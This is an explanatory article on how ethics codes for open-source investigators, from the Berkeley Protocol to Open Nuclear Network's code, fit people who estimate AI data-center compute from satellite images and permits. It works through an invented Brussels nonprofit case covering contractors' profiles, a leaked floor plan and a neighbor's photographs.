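# Professional ethics and standards for open-source investigators, and their use in monitoring AI compute

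## What open-source investigators do, and who monitors AI compute

Open-source investigators establish facts from material that anyone may lawfully see, buy or request, such as satellite images, company filings, government permits and social-media posts. War-crimes investigators, reporters and arms-control analysts developed the methods, largely to study places they could not enter. In the past few years, some researchers have applied them to the data centers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A compute monitor is a person or group outside government that uses these methods to estimate how much AI compute (the computing hardware behind AI systems, and its use) each company or country has, and where.

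The older fields wrote their rules for their own work, with judges, readers or victims in mind, while a compute monitor looks mostly at buildings. How well those rules fit compute monitoring is far from settled, and depends first on what counts as an open source.

### Open and closed sources

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) defines open source information as information that any member of the public can observe, purchase or request without special legal status or unauthorized access. An open-source investigation uses such information to gather facts or evidence. The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) published the manual with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley.

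Observation covers anything a person can reach with a web browser. This includes sites that require a login, provided that anyone can register where access is legal and the viewer bypasses no privacy or security controls. On that reading, a LinkedIn profile that any registered member can open qualifies. Purchase covers commercial satellite images and paid databases if the seller will deal with anybody, which excludes services open only to police or licensed private investigators. Request means applying to a state body under freedom-of-information law, where the body must answer everyone in the same way. Asking a company or private person for information does not count.

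Closed source information is information that the law protects or that only some people can access. An investigator may still obtain it legally, through a court process or from someone who volunteers it. OHCHR also classes anything an investigator learns by communicating with another internet user as closed. Material that a hacker, a leaker or a careless third party has put online without the owner's consent is technically open source because it is public, but law or ethics may restrict how an investigator uses it.

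Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is open source information collected to inform a decision, most often a military or political one, but many people use the term for any open-source investigation. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* applies it to the mapping of data centers, for instance, while Nieman Reports' *Open-Source Journalism in a Wired World* describes the label as popular and misleading. Open-source software, by contrast, is code that anyone may inspect, modify and reuse. Investigators often work with such software, but an open source need not involve it.

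### Three working traditions

Lawyers and human-rights investigators turned to open sources out of necessity. A United Nations commission of inquiry or the International Criminal Court often starts work long after the events, may never get into the country, and seldom has full police powers there. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open sources alongside first-hand accounts. Its final report was one reason the Human Rights Council set up a separate body to carry out judicial investigations, and the mission then handed its material to that body. The Gambia also relied on the mission's reports when it brought its genocide case against Myanmar before the International Court of Justice. Because material can pass from one proceeding to another, these lawyers and investigators care most about whether a judge could later check where each item came from, who handled it, and whether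 anyone altered it. OHCHR acknowledges that its documentation requirements may be stricter than those customary in journalism or advocacy.

Journalists write for readers, and ideally a reader with the same materials could follow the same steps to the same conclusion. The investigative group Bellingcat, which Eliot Higgins founded in 2014, became known for investigating the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 that July. Higgins and other volunteers used social-media footage to corroborate claims that a missile launcher held by pro-Russian militiamen had fired from occupied Ukrainian territory. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC now have their own open-source investigation teams. Of these examples, the academic Adrian Zenz's discovery, recounted in Nieman Reports, is the closest to what compute monitors do. He found the first clues to the internment camps in Xinjiang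 in construction tenders on Chinese local-government websites, and satellite images then confirmed the size and location of several camps.

Weapons and security analysts have the longest history. Governments were gathering intelligence from foreign newspapers and radio broadcasts in the first half of the twentieth century. The International Atomic Energy Agency now has a satellite-imagery team for checking nuclear safeguards, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites as a precedent. The Federation, an American nonprofit with a long record in nuclear arms control, has also published a guide to reading satellite images that uses a Chinese reactor as its example. Volunteers do similar work. One pseudonymous analyst counts Russian tank losses in Ukraine, and another observer tracks ships through the Turkish straits. Weapons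 and security analysts study equipment and sites more than individuals, and they often write for officials who have decisions to make, so their work is frequently OSINT in the strict sense. Compute monitors resemble these analysts most, though a monitor who publishes a free map also serves the general public, as a journalist does.

### Why anyone counts compute, and the traces it leaves

Developers need compute for large training runs and for the experiments that lead to further progress, so Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* treats the construction of large data centers as an early and concrete signal of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, does the best-known work of this kind. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, gave 404 Media another reason for the work: insiders have a lot of proprietary data about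 AI, and many other people have none. The Federation of American Scientists adds that officials could use the figures to plan electricity supply, residents could use them to hold a developer to its permits, and international bodies could use them to check compliance with future agreements on AI.

Counting is possible because the largest sites are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three kinds of equipment together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof; rows of long, rectangular backup generators, usually diesel, along its sides; and a nearby substation, where high-voltage power arrives from the grid. The data hall is usually the largest building in view, often with a flat, pale roof. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

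Investigators can also use public records. A data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit file gives their number and power. Sometimes it also contains blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies disclose some facts themselves. Crusoe, the developer of a large site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in an impact report, and Elon Musk has posted on X about the Colossus data centers of his company xAI.

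These methods don't work at every site. Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Satellite images also can't show the chips inside a building, and Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to extract from such images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts their point about what is indoors but argues that images can verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Identifying who uses the chips is even harder, since AI companies rent space from cloud companies on terms that are often secret.

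Monitors also need a common unit, because different sites hold different chips. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which measures computing power as a number of H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the theoretical peak of one H100. For example, Xataka's Spanish-language article *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, or some 81,000 H100-equivalents.

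### Who does the estimating

Epoch AI opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub on November 4, 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) listed 13 large sites in the United States, which together had about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1,246 megawatts and computing capacity equivalent to about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips.

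As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the hub covers 46 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. A site's absence from the hub is therefore weak evidence that no site exists, especially outside the United States, since most of the entries are for U.S. sites.

The work has three stages. Discovery starts from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. When Epoch's researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched free satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. In the research stage, the team buys high-resolution images or commissions new ones, and reads permits and company statements. Occasionally it also uses drone video and thermal images. In the analysis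 stage, the researchers use cooling equipment and chip data to estimate power, compute and cost. They concentrate on sites that opened in 2024 or later, include a planned site only once construction has begun, and set a lower size threshold abroad to balance geographic coverage. Everything is free to the public, including the commissioned satellite images, as Epoch AI (2025) announced at the launch.

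The Federation of American Scientists tested how much satellite images alone can establish, using two sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before supports this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and in August the steel still seemed to be nearing completion. The later images are stronger evidence against the claim because the April image was taken 18 days before the press release, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The opening date also slipped. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then that an initial phase would be complete in December 2026.

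The second site was xAI's first Colossus data center, also in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, and by then the company had permanent approval for 15. This is the best example so far of monitoring that changed what a company did, though the extra turbines were discovered from an airplane rather than by satellite. The study is also not a fully independent check on Epoch AI, because its author had worked on the hub as a fellow and used the hub's annotated images of Colossus.

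Several others do related work but differ in who funds them and what they track. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its data-center model to companies. Cleanview, another commercial service, tracks the construction of more than a thousand American data centers; its team analyzed thousands of satellite images for *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. At Harvard, Gianluca Guidi, Francesca Dominici and colleagues used satellite images to list 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest class, across the United States. According to Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*, they estimated the sites' electricity use and carbon emissions but did not try to count chips. Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory publish directories of locations, of uneven accuracy. The laboratory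 is part of the United States government, so it is not a compute monitor in the sense above.

### An invented case

The rules are easier to weigh against a concrete file, so take an invented one. A nonprofit in Brussels has four analysts, who suspect that a campus in an EU country is an undeclared AI data center. An imagined agreement requires the declaration of every site above 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little more than the estimate for Horinger, which Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, count among the largest data centers in China by AI computing capacity. It is also about one sixteenth of Colossus 2. The nonprofit holds five kinds of material:

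1. Satellite images of the campus, which anyone could buy.
2. A public air permit for 40 backup generators of 2.5 megawatts each, 100 megawatts in all.
3. The LinkedIn profiles of 12 contractors.
4. A floor plan that somebody posted on a forum without the owner's consent.
5. Photographs that a neighbor took and emailed to the analysts, with faces and number plates in them.

The nonprofit's analysts already have a location, so they only need to test a suspicion about it. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone can find an unknown data center, since the buildings may look too generic. But the analysts may find no news report or company statement to compare with their own reading, because a 100-megawatt permit puts the campus near the size below which, according to Epoch AI, many data centers escape notice. The permit also leaves the campus's size uncertain, because backup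 generators sometimes cover much less than a site's peak demand.

Under OHCHR's definition, the satellite images and the permit are clearly open sources. So are the LinkedIn profiles, if any member can view them. The floor plan is technically open, but its use is in doubt. The photographs are closed because the neighbor sent them privately, though the same faces and number plates would count as open source information if the neighbor had posted them on a public web page. The satellite images and the permit describe a facility, while the other sources lead to people: the 12 contractors, whoever posted the plan, passers-by and drivers, and the neighbor, whose house a reader could probably locate from the angle of the photographs.

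## Which code applies: the Berkeley Protocol, newsroom rules and NGO rules

People who monitor AI compute belong to no established profession, so no code of ethics applies to them automatically. The four analysts in Brussels would have to choose one. Their options are a United Nations manual for people who investigate atrocities, the rules of newsrooms, and the codes of several nonprofits, including one that nuclear-weapons analysts wrote for themselves. One of these, for example, would require them to turn away the photographs that the neighbor emailed.

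### The Berkeley Protocol and its 14 principles

The Berkeley Protocol is a non-binding guide. Its authority rests on the standing of its two publishers and on a practical warning from OHCHR that anyone who collects online material may have to defend their methods as a witness at a trial. That will be easier for an investigator who has followed a known standard.

OHCHR wrote the Berkeley Protocol mainly for staff of tribunals, war-crimes units, commissions of inquiry and NGOs who investigate international crimes and human-rights violations in order to hold somebody to account. It says the guidance can also serve investigations for national or municipal courts, and that independent researchers, who are often the first to publish, may find it instructive. Compute monitors are therefore outside the core audience, though a monitor whose findings reached a court would come close to it. OHCHR expects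 investigators to adapt the methods to their own mandate and resources, and it recommends no particular tools because tools change.

The 14 principles fall into professional, methodological and ethical groups. The first professional principle is accountability, which means keeping a consistent record of every step, from finding an item to reporting on it, and of the software used. Competency means having the training for the task, crediting contributors who want credit when that is safe, and admitting gaps in the data. Objectivity requires working with several hypotheses without favoring any. OHCHR also advises running several searches in different search engines and browsers, because results vary with the device, its location and the user's search history. In the invented case, the analysts would have to keep considering that the campus might be a warehouse, or a data center with few AI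 chips.

Legality means knowing which laws apply, especially on data protection, and remembering that collecting public information can still intrude on someone's privacy. OHCHR warns of the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of public information become revealing when combined. In the invented case, a contractor's profile might give a trade and a town, and the permit gives the site, so a reader with both could work out who installed the generators. Security awareness, the last of the professional principles, means that each investigator should leave as small a digital trail as possible and assess the threats before starting.

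The methodological principles govern how investigators handle material. Accuracy means relying only on credible sources, disclosing their weaknesses and never overstating a conclusion. Data minimization means collecting an item only if it is necessary for a stated purpose and proportionate to it. This favors picking items by hand over automated bulk collection, although OHCHR accepts bulk collection in some cases. Preservation guards against collecting too little. Platforms remove posts and users edit them, so an investigator should save relevant material early and keep it readable for years. Security by design means keeping software up to date and using connections that don't reveal who is looking. If the analysts in the invented case browsed the campus owner's website from their office connection, the owner might notice.

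Data minimization is the principle that fits compute monitors least well. OHCHR took it from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on information about identifiable living people, but widened it to all digital information. Followed strictly, it would discourage a monitor from saving permits and company web pages for every possible site before suspecting any of them, and some of those pages may be gone by the time a suspicion arises. OHCHR's reasons for the principle are privacy, security holes and the cost of storing and reviewing too much. A permit for diesel generators raises few privacy concerns, so a monitor could reasonably keep the principle for the contractors' profiles and relax it for documents about buildings.

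The ethical principle of dignity requires investigators to consider everyone's human rights, including those of the accused, and how much suffering a report shows. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes an investigation into the execution of Armenian soldiers at Sev Lake. Only the position of the bodies mattered, so the investigators obscured the bodies but left their positions visible. Humility means consulting experts on what one doesn't know and correcting errors. Inclusivity means drawing on a range of perspectives and noticing whose lives leave few traces online. Independence requires investigators to avoid conflicts of interest, and OHCHR recommends openness about funding as a safeguard. Transparency, in OHCHR's sense, concerns how investigators present themselves to others, which includes the difficult issue of false identities.

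Most of this also applies to data centers. But none of the 14 principles covers estimating a quantity, and a compute monitor's main product is an estimate.

### What newsrooms and nonprofits ask of their staff

Newsroom codes vary widely in length. The code of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, is under a thousand words long, according to AP's *For a Century, Journalists Have Had a Voluntary Ethics Code* (2026). SPJ (2014) sets out four principles: seek truth and report it, minimize harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. SPJ calls the code a guide rather than a set of rules, and notes that the First Amendment bars legal enforcement.

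The SPJ code may soon change. According to Phoenix SPJ's *SPJ to review its nearly 100-year-old Code of Ethics* (2025), the society's board voted on November 14, 2025 to review it, and the ethics committee aimed to present recommendations by the end of 2026. Members would then vote on whatever the board approved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) gives AI and the rise of creator journalists as reasons for the revision.

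The current edition of the BBC's guidelines, which is more than 300 pages long, replaced the 2019 edition on September 1, 2025. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that the new edition put impartiality ahead of accuracy. BBC (2025) has separate chapters on privacy, fairness, conflicts of interest and, more usefully for anyone who publishes estimates, statistics and data. The BBC's *Draft Editorial Guidelines 2024* (2024), a consultation text, proposed that private information should normally become public only where the public interest outweighs the person's legitimate expectation of privacy.

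Organizations that specialize in open-source investigation have written codes more specific to that work. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* resembles a newsroom code with additions for online research. Researchers may use generative AI to help work out where a photograph was taken if a human employee verifies the result and readers are told, but nobody may use it to write articles or make images. Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) requires that any public posts used serve both an investigative purpose and the public interest. The Centre for Information Resilience, which publishes *Our Ethics*, documents war crimes, online abuse and disinformation. It rates material for privacy to flag anything whose publication could endanger the people in it.

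The Centre was also one of seven organizations behind ObSINT's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023). The guidelines are non-binding, and promoting them is the job of ObSINT, a registered Finnish NGO since July 2025. They rest on five principles: accuracy, community, diversity, accountability, and balance and responsibility. The community principle is unusual because it commits investigators to share data, tools and findings with other investigators and with the people affected, where that is legal and safe. Balance and responsibility means putting the public interest ahead of what the tools make possible. Diversity covers both who takes part in the research and which sources they use.

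Open Nuclear Network, a program that analyzes nuclear risks from open sources, adopted its code in June 2020. Its *Code Of Ethics* (2020) credits guidance from the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organization, and from the journalists' associations. The table compares this code with SPJ's code and the three others from open-source groups.

| Duty | SPJ | Bellingcat | Centre for Information Resilience | ObSINT | Open Nuclear Network |
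|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before publishing | Verify information before releasing it | Authors double-check; fellow researchers fact-check and review | Make clear what has not passed full verification | Several sources where possible; peer review; a stated level of confidence | Internal peer review; where appropriate, a "red team" that tests the hypotheses |
| Show the work | Give access to source material when relevant and appropriate | Be open about methods, tools and sources | State aims and methods; explain redactions and gaps | Give readers what they need to replicate the investigation | Publish replication materials for quantitative research |
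| Keep fact apart from opinion | Label advocacy and commentary | Keep personal views out of the work | Mark the organization's own judgments | Use unemotive language that reflects the level of confidence | Separate fact from commentary, criticism and advocacy |
| Protect people | Minimize harm | Publish private details only for fully justifiable public-interest reasons | Anonymize victims, witnesses and alleged individual perpetrators unless the public interest is strong enough | Collect as little personal data as the aims allow; pseudonymize early | Respect reasonable expectations of privacy; anonymize, but keep the original files |
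| Handle conflicts of interest | Act independently | Tell editors and senior staff of any personal or financial stake | Keep full editorial independence | Disclose possible conflicts alongside the findings | Avoid conflicts; disclose unavoidable ones to leadership |

Much of this agreement exists because later codes drew on earlier ones. ObSINT built on the Berkeley Protocol, the Centre for Information Resilience used both, and Open Nuclear Network borrowed from SPJ. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that separate groups reached the same rules independently.

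The differences would affect a compute monitor more. Open Nuclear Network requires its staff to report conflicts of interest to their leadership. ObSINT also wants readers told, which matters if a chipmaker or a rival cloud company has paid for an estimate. Bellingcat promises a right of reply, meaning that anyone it accuses of wrongdoing can answer before publication. The codes of the Centre for Information Resilience and Open Nuclear Network don't include one. Both groups mostly study governments, armed groups or anonymous propagandists, who may not answer anyway, but a data-center company has a press office that could respond.

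### Does the Protocol work for journalists?

Gisela Pérez de Acha, an investigative reporter, argued in 2026 that the Berkeley Protocol is of little use to her profession. She had taught open-source reporting at Berkeley with Alexa Koenig, one of the Protocol's coordinators. In PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, a post on a technology blog, she accepts most of the Protocol's principles but objects to its language and purpose. She says it reads like a law and presupposes a trial at which the accused has a right to due process, whereas reporters answer to the public and work to a deadline.

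Pérez de Acha would leave out data minimization. She argues that it makes sense for a prosecutor, because collecting too much can violate privacy and damage the case, but that a reporter only needs to ask whether a public post is relevant to the story. She would also drop the formal chain of custody, a chronological record of who has held each item and what they did with it. She expects it to produce "compliance theater" for a reporter on deadline. She proposes a short list of rules: don't hack, don't break the law, don't doxx people (publish private details in order to harass or threaten them), don't take advantage of sources, check facts against several sources, and verify images before publishing them.

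OHCHR had already conceded part of this by acknowledging that its requirements may be more rigorous than journalism's, but it did not exempt journalists. It lists media outlets among the places where the investigators it addresses work, and it says that anyone who follows its methods, whatever their purpose, will maximize the chance that a court can use the material. The disagreement is therefore about whether reporters should do the extra work when their material may never be used in court. The Myanmar mission's findings did end up in court, but few reporters have the years and the mandate that a mission has.

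Pérez de Acha and OHCHR are closer on data minimization than she suggests. For online content, OHCHR asks whether an item is relevant to a particular investigation, which is nearly the question she wants reporters to ask. They still disagree about the paperwork, which includes preliminary assessments and written policies on how long to keep material and when to delete it. A European newsroom also can't escape the duty to minimize data by leaving it out of a protocol, because the GDPR imposes it too, subject to exceptions for journalism. Her case against the chain of custody is stronger. OHCHR limits record-keeping to what is possible and reasonable, but a reporter with three hours can do little more than save a copy and note where it came from.

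Compute monitors need two rules about which kind of evidence should confirm which. In 2017 Bellingcat located the site of an execution from social-media videos and satellite images, and noted what looked like bloodstains on the ground. Pérez de Acha would treat such a finding as a lead until a witness or a physical test had confirmed that the stains were blood. Bellingcat has the reverse rule for anonymous sources. It treats what they tell its researchers as only a lead until open or reproducible evidence confirms it. Satellite images can't identify chips, so monitors benefit from talking to people with direct knowledge of a site, but Khazna's doubtful claim about the steel structures at Ajman is a reason to check what such people say.

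The deadline central to her argument hardly affects compute monitors. They follow a site for months or years and can revise an estimate when a new image arrives, so they have time to keep the records that OHCHR recommends. The invented nonprofit has a particular reason to keep them, because if it reported that the campus was above the declaration threshold, the operator or its government could contest the finding under the imagined agreement. Officials would then want to know when each image was taken and whether anyone had altered it. It would be worth keeping records close to OHCHR's standard for the satellite images and the permit, since the finding would rest on them.

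### Law, then code, then safety, accuracy and dignity

Adopting a code does not settle every case, because its rules can conflict. Koenig (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, proposed a method for dilemmas, which she defines as situations where every available action compromises at least one ethical principle. The investigator first considers the law, which depends on who and where they are and what they intend. For example, a police officer may need a warrant to monitor a social-media page that a private person may watch freely. The investigator then consults their professional code, if they have one. If the code does not address the dilemma, they weigh the options against three values that, in her view, most open-source investigators share.

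Those values are safety, accuracy and dignity. Safety covers the physical, digital and psychological well-being of everyone affected, including bystanders, investigators and perpetrators, and Koenig would give it priority. Accuracy includes trying to disprove one's own finding. Dignity means treating people as more than a means to an end, and can include asking their consent before using sensitive material they posted.

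This method puts the law first but does not strictly require investigators to obey it. Koenig writes that investigators who ignore the law should do so knowingly, aware of the harm it may do to their reputation, the investigation and other people. Open Nuclear Network is stricter and commits its staff to always obeying the law, which Pérez de Acha's list also requires. A registered nonprofit with employees would be unwise to take the looser view, because its staff would be exposed to the risks too.

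Suppose, in the invented case, that a few of the 12 contractors mention on LinkedIn that they installed liquid cooling for AI servers at the campus. Their posts would be good evidence of what the buildings are for, and the analysts would like to cite them.

- Law: the profiles are personal data even though any member can read them, so EU data-protection law applies. Whether the nonprofit can use an exception for journalism depends on the country's rules and on its purpose. The law may permit some use of the profiles, then, but not necessarily every use.
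- Professional code: the analysts have none unless the nonprofit has adopted one. With Bellingcat's standards they would have to justify publishing any private detail, and the contractors are not suspected of anything. With Open Nuclear Network's they would anonymize the profiles and keep the originals in case somebody challenged the finding. Neither code favors naming the contractors.
- Safety, accuracy and dignity: removing the names may not be enough, because a reader could search for a quoted phrase and find its author. An employer might then dismiss a contractor who seemed to have given away a secret. Accuracy pulls the other way, since readers can't judge evidence they can't see. And the contractors would become instruments in a dispute between the nonprofit and their client, without anyone having asked them.

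The analysts could use the profiles as a lead, look for the same fact in the permit file or the satellite images, and quote none of the profiles. If they found no confirmation, they should tell readers that part of the evidence is unpublished and lower their stated confidence. This would weaken the report but make the contractors safer.

The neighbor's photographs raise the conflict that Koenig uses as an example. When an organization publishes the coordinates from which somebody filmed a video, its finding becomes easier to trust, but the person who filmed it becomes easier to find. Blurring faces and number plates would protect the passers-by but not the neighbor.

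The method helps less with the floor plan. Whoever drew it or owns the building may have legal rights in it, so the law might settle the matter. If not, the codes differ. Pérez de Acha counts as open source only what is public by design or available through legal means, which would probably exclude a plan posted without consent, while OHCHR's definition includes it with a warning. Dignity has almost no bearing on a drawing of a server hall, but safety would still matter for the guards and technicians an intruder might meet, and for whoever posted the plan. Most of the potential loss falls on a company, however, and Koenig's list of those whose interests matter consists of people and their communities.

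### A code for people who watch facilities

Analysts of nuclear weapons have already had to handle evidence about objects and sites. In *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, Hanham and Shin (2020) recount how Melissa Hanham studied a published photograph of a purported nuclear warhead, making realistic guesses about its size and examining each wire on its surface. She decided not to publish the measurements because they might reveal details of weapons design. Hanham and Shin found that analysts like her had almost no guidance, and that the little there was was meant for journalists, human-rights activists or scientists.

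The Stanley Center's *Readout and Recommendations* records a July 2019 workshop that the Center and Open Nuclear Network held with analysts, journalists and satellite-image companies. The Stanley Center later published cases and a workbook for practitioners, and Open Nuclear Network wrote its code. Of all the candidates, that code is the best starting point for a compute monitor, for reasons involving both harm and arithmetic.

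Open Nuclear Network's code covers harms that the other codes mostly leave out. It forbids staff to solicit information that could endanger the security of an organization as well as a person. Staff should also avoid publishing anything that escalates a conflict, and seek guidance from peers and leadership to guard against it. In the invented case, the analysts came across the floor plan without soliciting it, so the code might let them look at it. That wouldn't mean they could publish it, since Open Nuclear Network holds that legal access to information does not ethically justify publishing it. The rule on escalation also applies, because accusing a country of hiding a data center from an agreement could damage that agreement, particularly if the accusation turned out to be false.

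The code also covers quantitative analysis, where compute monitors most often go wrong. Open Nuclear Network requires analysts to discuss how biased or non-random source data may distort a conclusion, explain the weight they give each kind of data, prefer probabilistic language, and report a median instead of a mean when a few extreme values would make the mean misleading.

Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 work out at about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the invented campus would need about 76 megawatts to reach the threshold of 90,000, and 100 megawatts would support about 118,000. With chips half as efficient, it would need about 152 megawatts, and its permit for 100 megawatts of generators would suggest that it was below the threshold. A report that gave only the figure of 118,000 would leave out the assumption about chip efficiency, which determines the result. Open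 Nuclear Network's rules would require the analysts to publish the calculation, so that the operator or a skeptical reader could redo it with a different chip.

A later version of the code might serve officials too. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (Laderman, Xu, Fowler and colleagues, 2022) proposed a code for both NGOs and verification organizations, the bodies that check whether states keep their agreements. Open Nuclear Network's *Nuclear Weapons Update December 2022*, by the Stanley Center for Peace and Security (2022), describes it as a framework that each organization can adapt. If an international body ever verified compute declarations, it could start from the same text as the nonprofits that watch the same sites.

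A code can apply to a subject instead of a profession. The Murad Code, for example, sets minimum standards for anyone who gathers information about sexual violence in conflict, whether police officer, reporter or volunteer, and has its own guide for open-source practitioners. Nuclear analysts still train newcomers in ethics, and some of the trainers have ties to the people now studying data centers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a course in July 2025 at which the Stanley Center taught the session on ethics, as FAS describes in *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*. FAS also published the satellite study of Ajman and Colossus.

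Still, a compute monitor could not adopt the nuclear code unchanged. Open Nuclear Network commits its staff to soliciting and collecting only open source information, so the four analysts in the invented case would have to turn away the neighbor's photographs, even though they are the only pictures taken from the ground. That restriction makes sense for an organization that wants governments on every side to trust it. Bellingcat, by contrast, would let researchers follow up even an anonymous tip, as long as they then confirmed it from open evidence.

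Its rules on personal data are also thin. The code tells staff to respect reasonable expectations of privacy and to anonymize, but it doesn't cover how long to keep a contractor's profile or how to assess the risk to that person. A European nonprofit could fill those gaps from ObSINT, which recommends a data-protection policy, a register of what the organization processes, and a formal impact assessment. The nonprofit would also need to offer a right of reply, as Bellingcat does, because the operator of a data center can often correct a mistake about its own building.

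Hanham and Shin acknowledge that few people from Asia, Africa or South America took part in the discussions behind the nuclear code. Compute monitors have the same weakness, since their coverage is thinnest outside the United States. They won't learn from a code written in the same circles how a Chinese or Emirati reader would see their work.

Hanham and Shin advise organizations to involve all their staff in writing a code, adopt it by consensus, and avoid using it as a checklist. The invented nonprofit, with its four analysts, could easily follow that advice. Copying another of Open Nuclear Network's arrangements, which gives the director the final word on publication whenever an ethical dilemma comes up, would be harder because in a group of four the director has probably worked on the estimate.

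## Justifying an investigation and collecting the material

Adopting a code would not give the four analysts in the invented case a reason to investigate this particular campus. OHCHR describes open-source investigations as formal and systematic online inquiries into "alleged wrongdoing", and Bellingcat tells its researchers to go no further than they reasonably must to obtain evidence of suspected wrongdoing. But building a large data center is normally lawful, and so is withholding details of the chips inside it. A compute monitor who took these rules literally could not investigate most of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's hub.

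### The public-interest statement

The guidelines from ObSINT suit monitors better because they justify an investigation by the public interest, which need not involve an accusation. ObSINT's examples include exposing crime and giving people reliable information to make informed decisions. It distinguishes the public interest from what the public finds interesting. Under the guidelines, every operation should have a clear statement of how and why it serves the public interest and what effect the investigators intend. Investigators should return to this statement throughout the research.

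ObSINT suggests two exercises to accompany the statement. The team lists the strengths and weaknesses of its argument for doing the research, and it assesses the risk of unwanted consequences, such as spreading information that could harm the public. A compute monitor can argue that officials and residents could use its figures, but a map of data centers also helps thieves, saboteurs and competitors, and companies are entitled to some privacy about their business.

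Investigators write such statements themselves and can make them as broad as they like. "The public should know about AI" would justify studying every server room in Europe. A statement limits investigators only if it includes a reason to stop. The example below is invented, as is the case it was written for.

> The question is whether the campus holds more than 90,000 H100-equivalents, the level above which the agreement requires a declaration. Governments rely on declarations to know how much AI compute exists and where, so if a site of this size is missing, they will act on a wrong total. The nonprofit wants somebody to declare the site or show that it is below the threshold. The analysts may be wrong, because the permit covers backup generators and gives no information about chips, and the buildings could be warehouses. A mistaken report could damage the agreement, and even an accurate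 one could attract intruders. The analysts will study the buildings, the power supply and the company. They will collect information about individual workers only if they have no other way to answer the question and an adviser outside the team agrees. They will close the file if their whole range of estimates falls below the threshold. They will review this statement after three months in any case.

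A statement like this also helps later, when others ask for the material. Bellingcat shares its datasets with other organizations only if they will build on the original purpose or have a new purpose that fits Bellingcat's goals. It collected videos of violence against journalists at Black Lives Matter protests for its own reporting, then shared them with the Global Legal Action Network, which was preparing a legal case against British exports of riot equipment to the United States. If a rival cloud company asked the Brussels nonprofit for its file on the campus, the statement would give the nonprofit grounds to refuse.

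### When to start studying one operator

OHCHR divides online inquiry into searching, which aims to answer a defined question, and monitoring, which is the regular review of a fixed set of sources. For monitoring, it recommends keeping a working list of websites and accounts, with the reason for following each one, the person responsible and how often they check it. Someone monitoring compute can keep a similar list of data center campuses, with the date of the latest satellite image of each. A general statement of public interest is enough to justify this work, since it consists of looking at buildings.

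Studying one operator is more intrusive than general monitoring because it can mean tracing owners and suppliers, reading workers' profiles and talking to people. OHCHR's guidance on monitoring includes no test for when to start studying one operator, so a monitor has to write one. A reasonable test is that the evidence about a site conflicts with what a law, permit or agreement requires of its operator, and that the monitor has looked for an innocent explanation and not found one.

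xAI's first Colossus site would have met this test, because photographs showed more gas turbines than its permits allowed. Khazna's claim about the steel structures at Ajman would not, because the satellite images contradicted only a press release. A question to the company's press office would have been enough. Nor should a site's size, a company's silence or the nationality of its owner count as a trigger. Most operators are secretive about their chips, and choosing targets by nationality would build the monitor's own suspicions into the results.

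The invented campus falls just short of the trigger, because its permit is consistent with a total above or below the threshold, depending on the chips. That justifies buying another satellite image, but not reading the contractors' profiles. The campus would meet the trigger if the new image showed cooling equipment for well over the 76 megawatts that recent chips would need to reach the threshold, the construction dates pointed to such chips, and the analysts could find no declaration.

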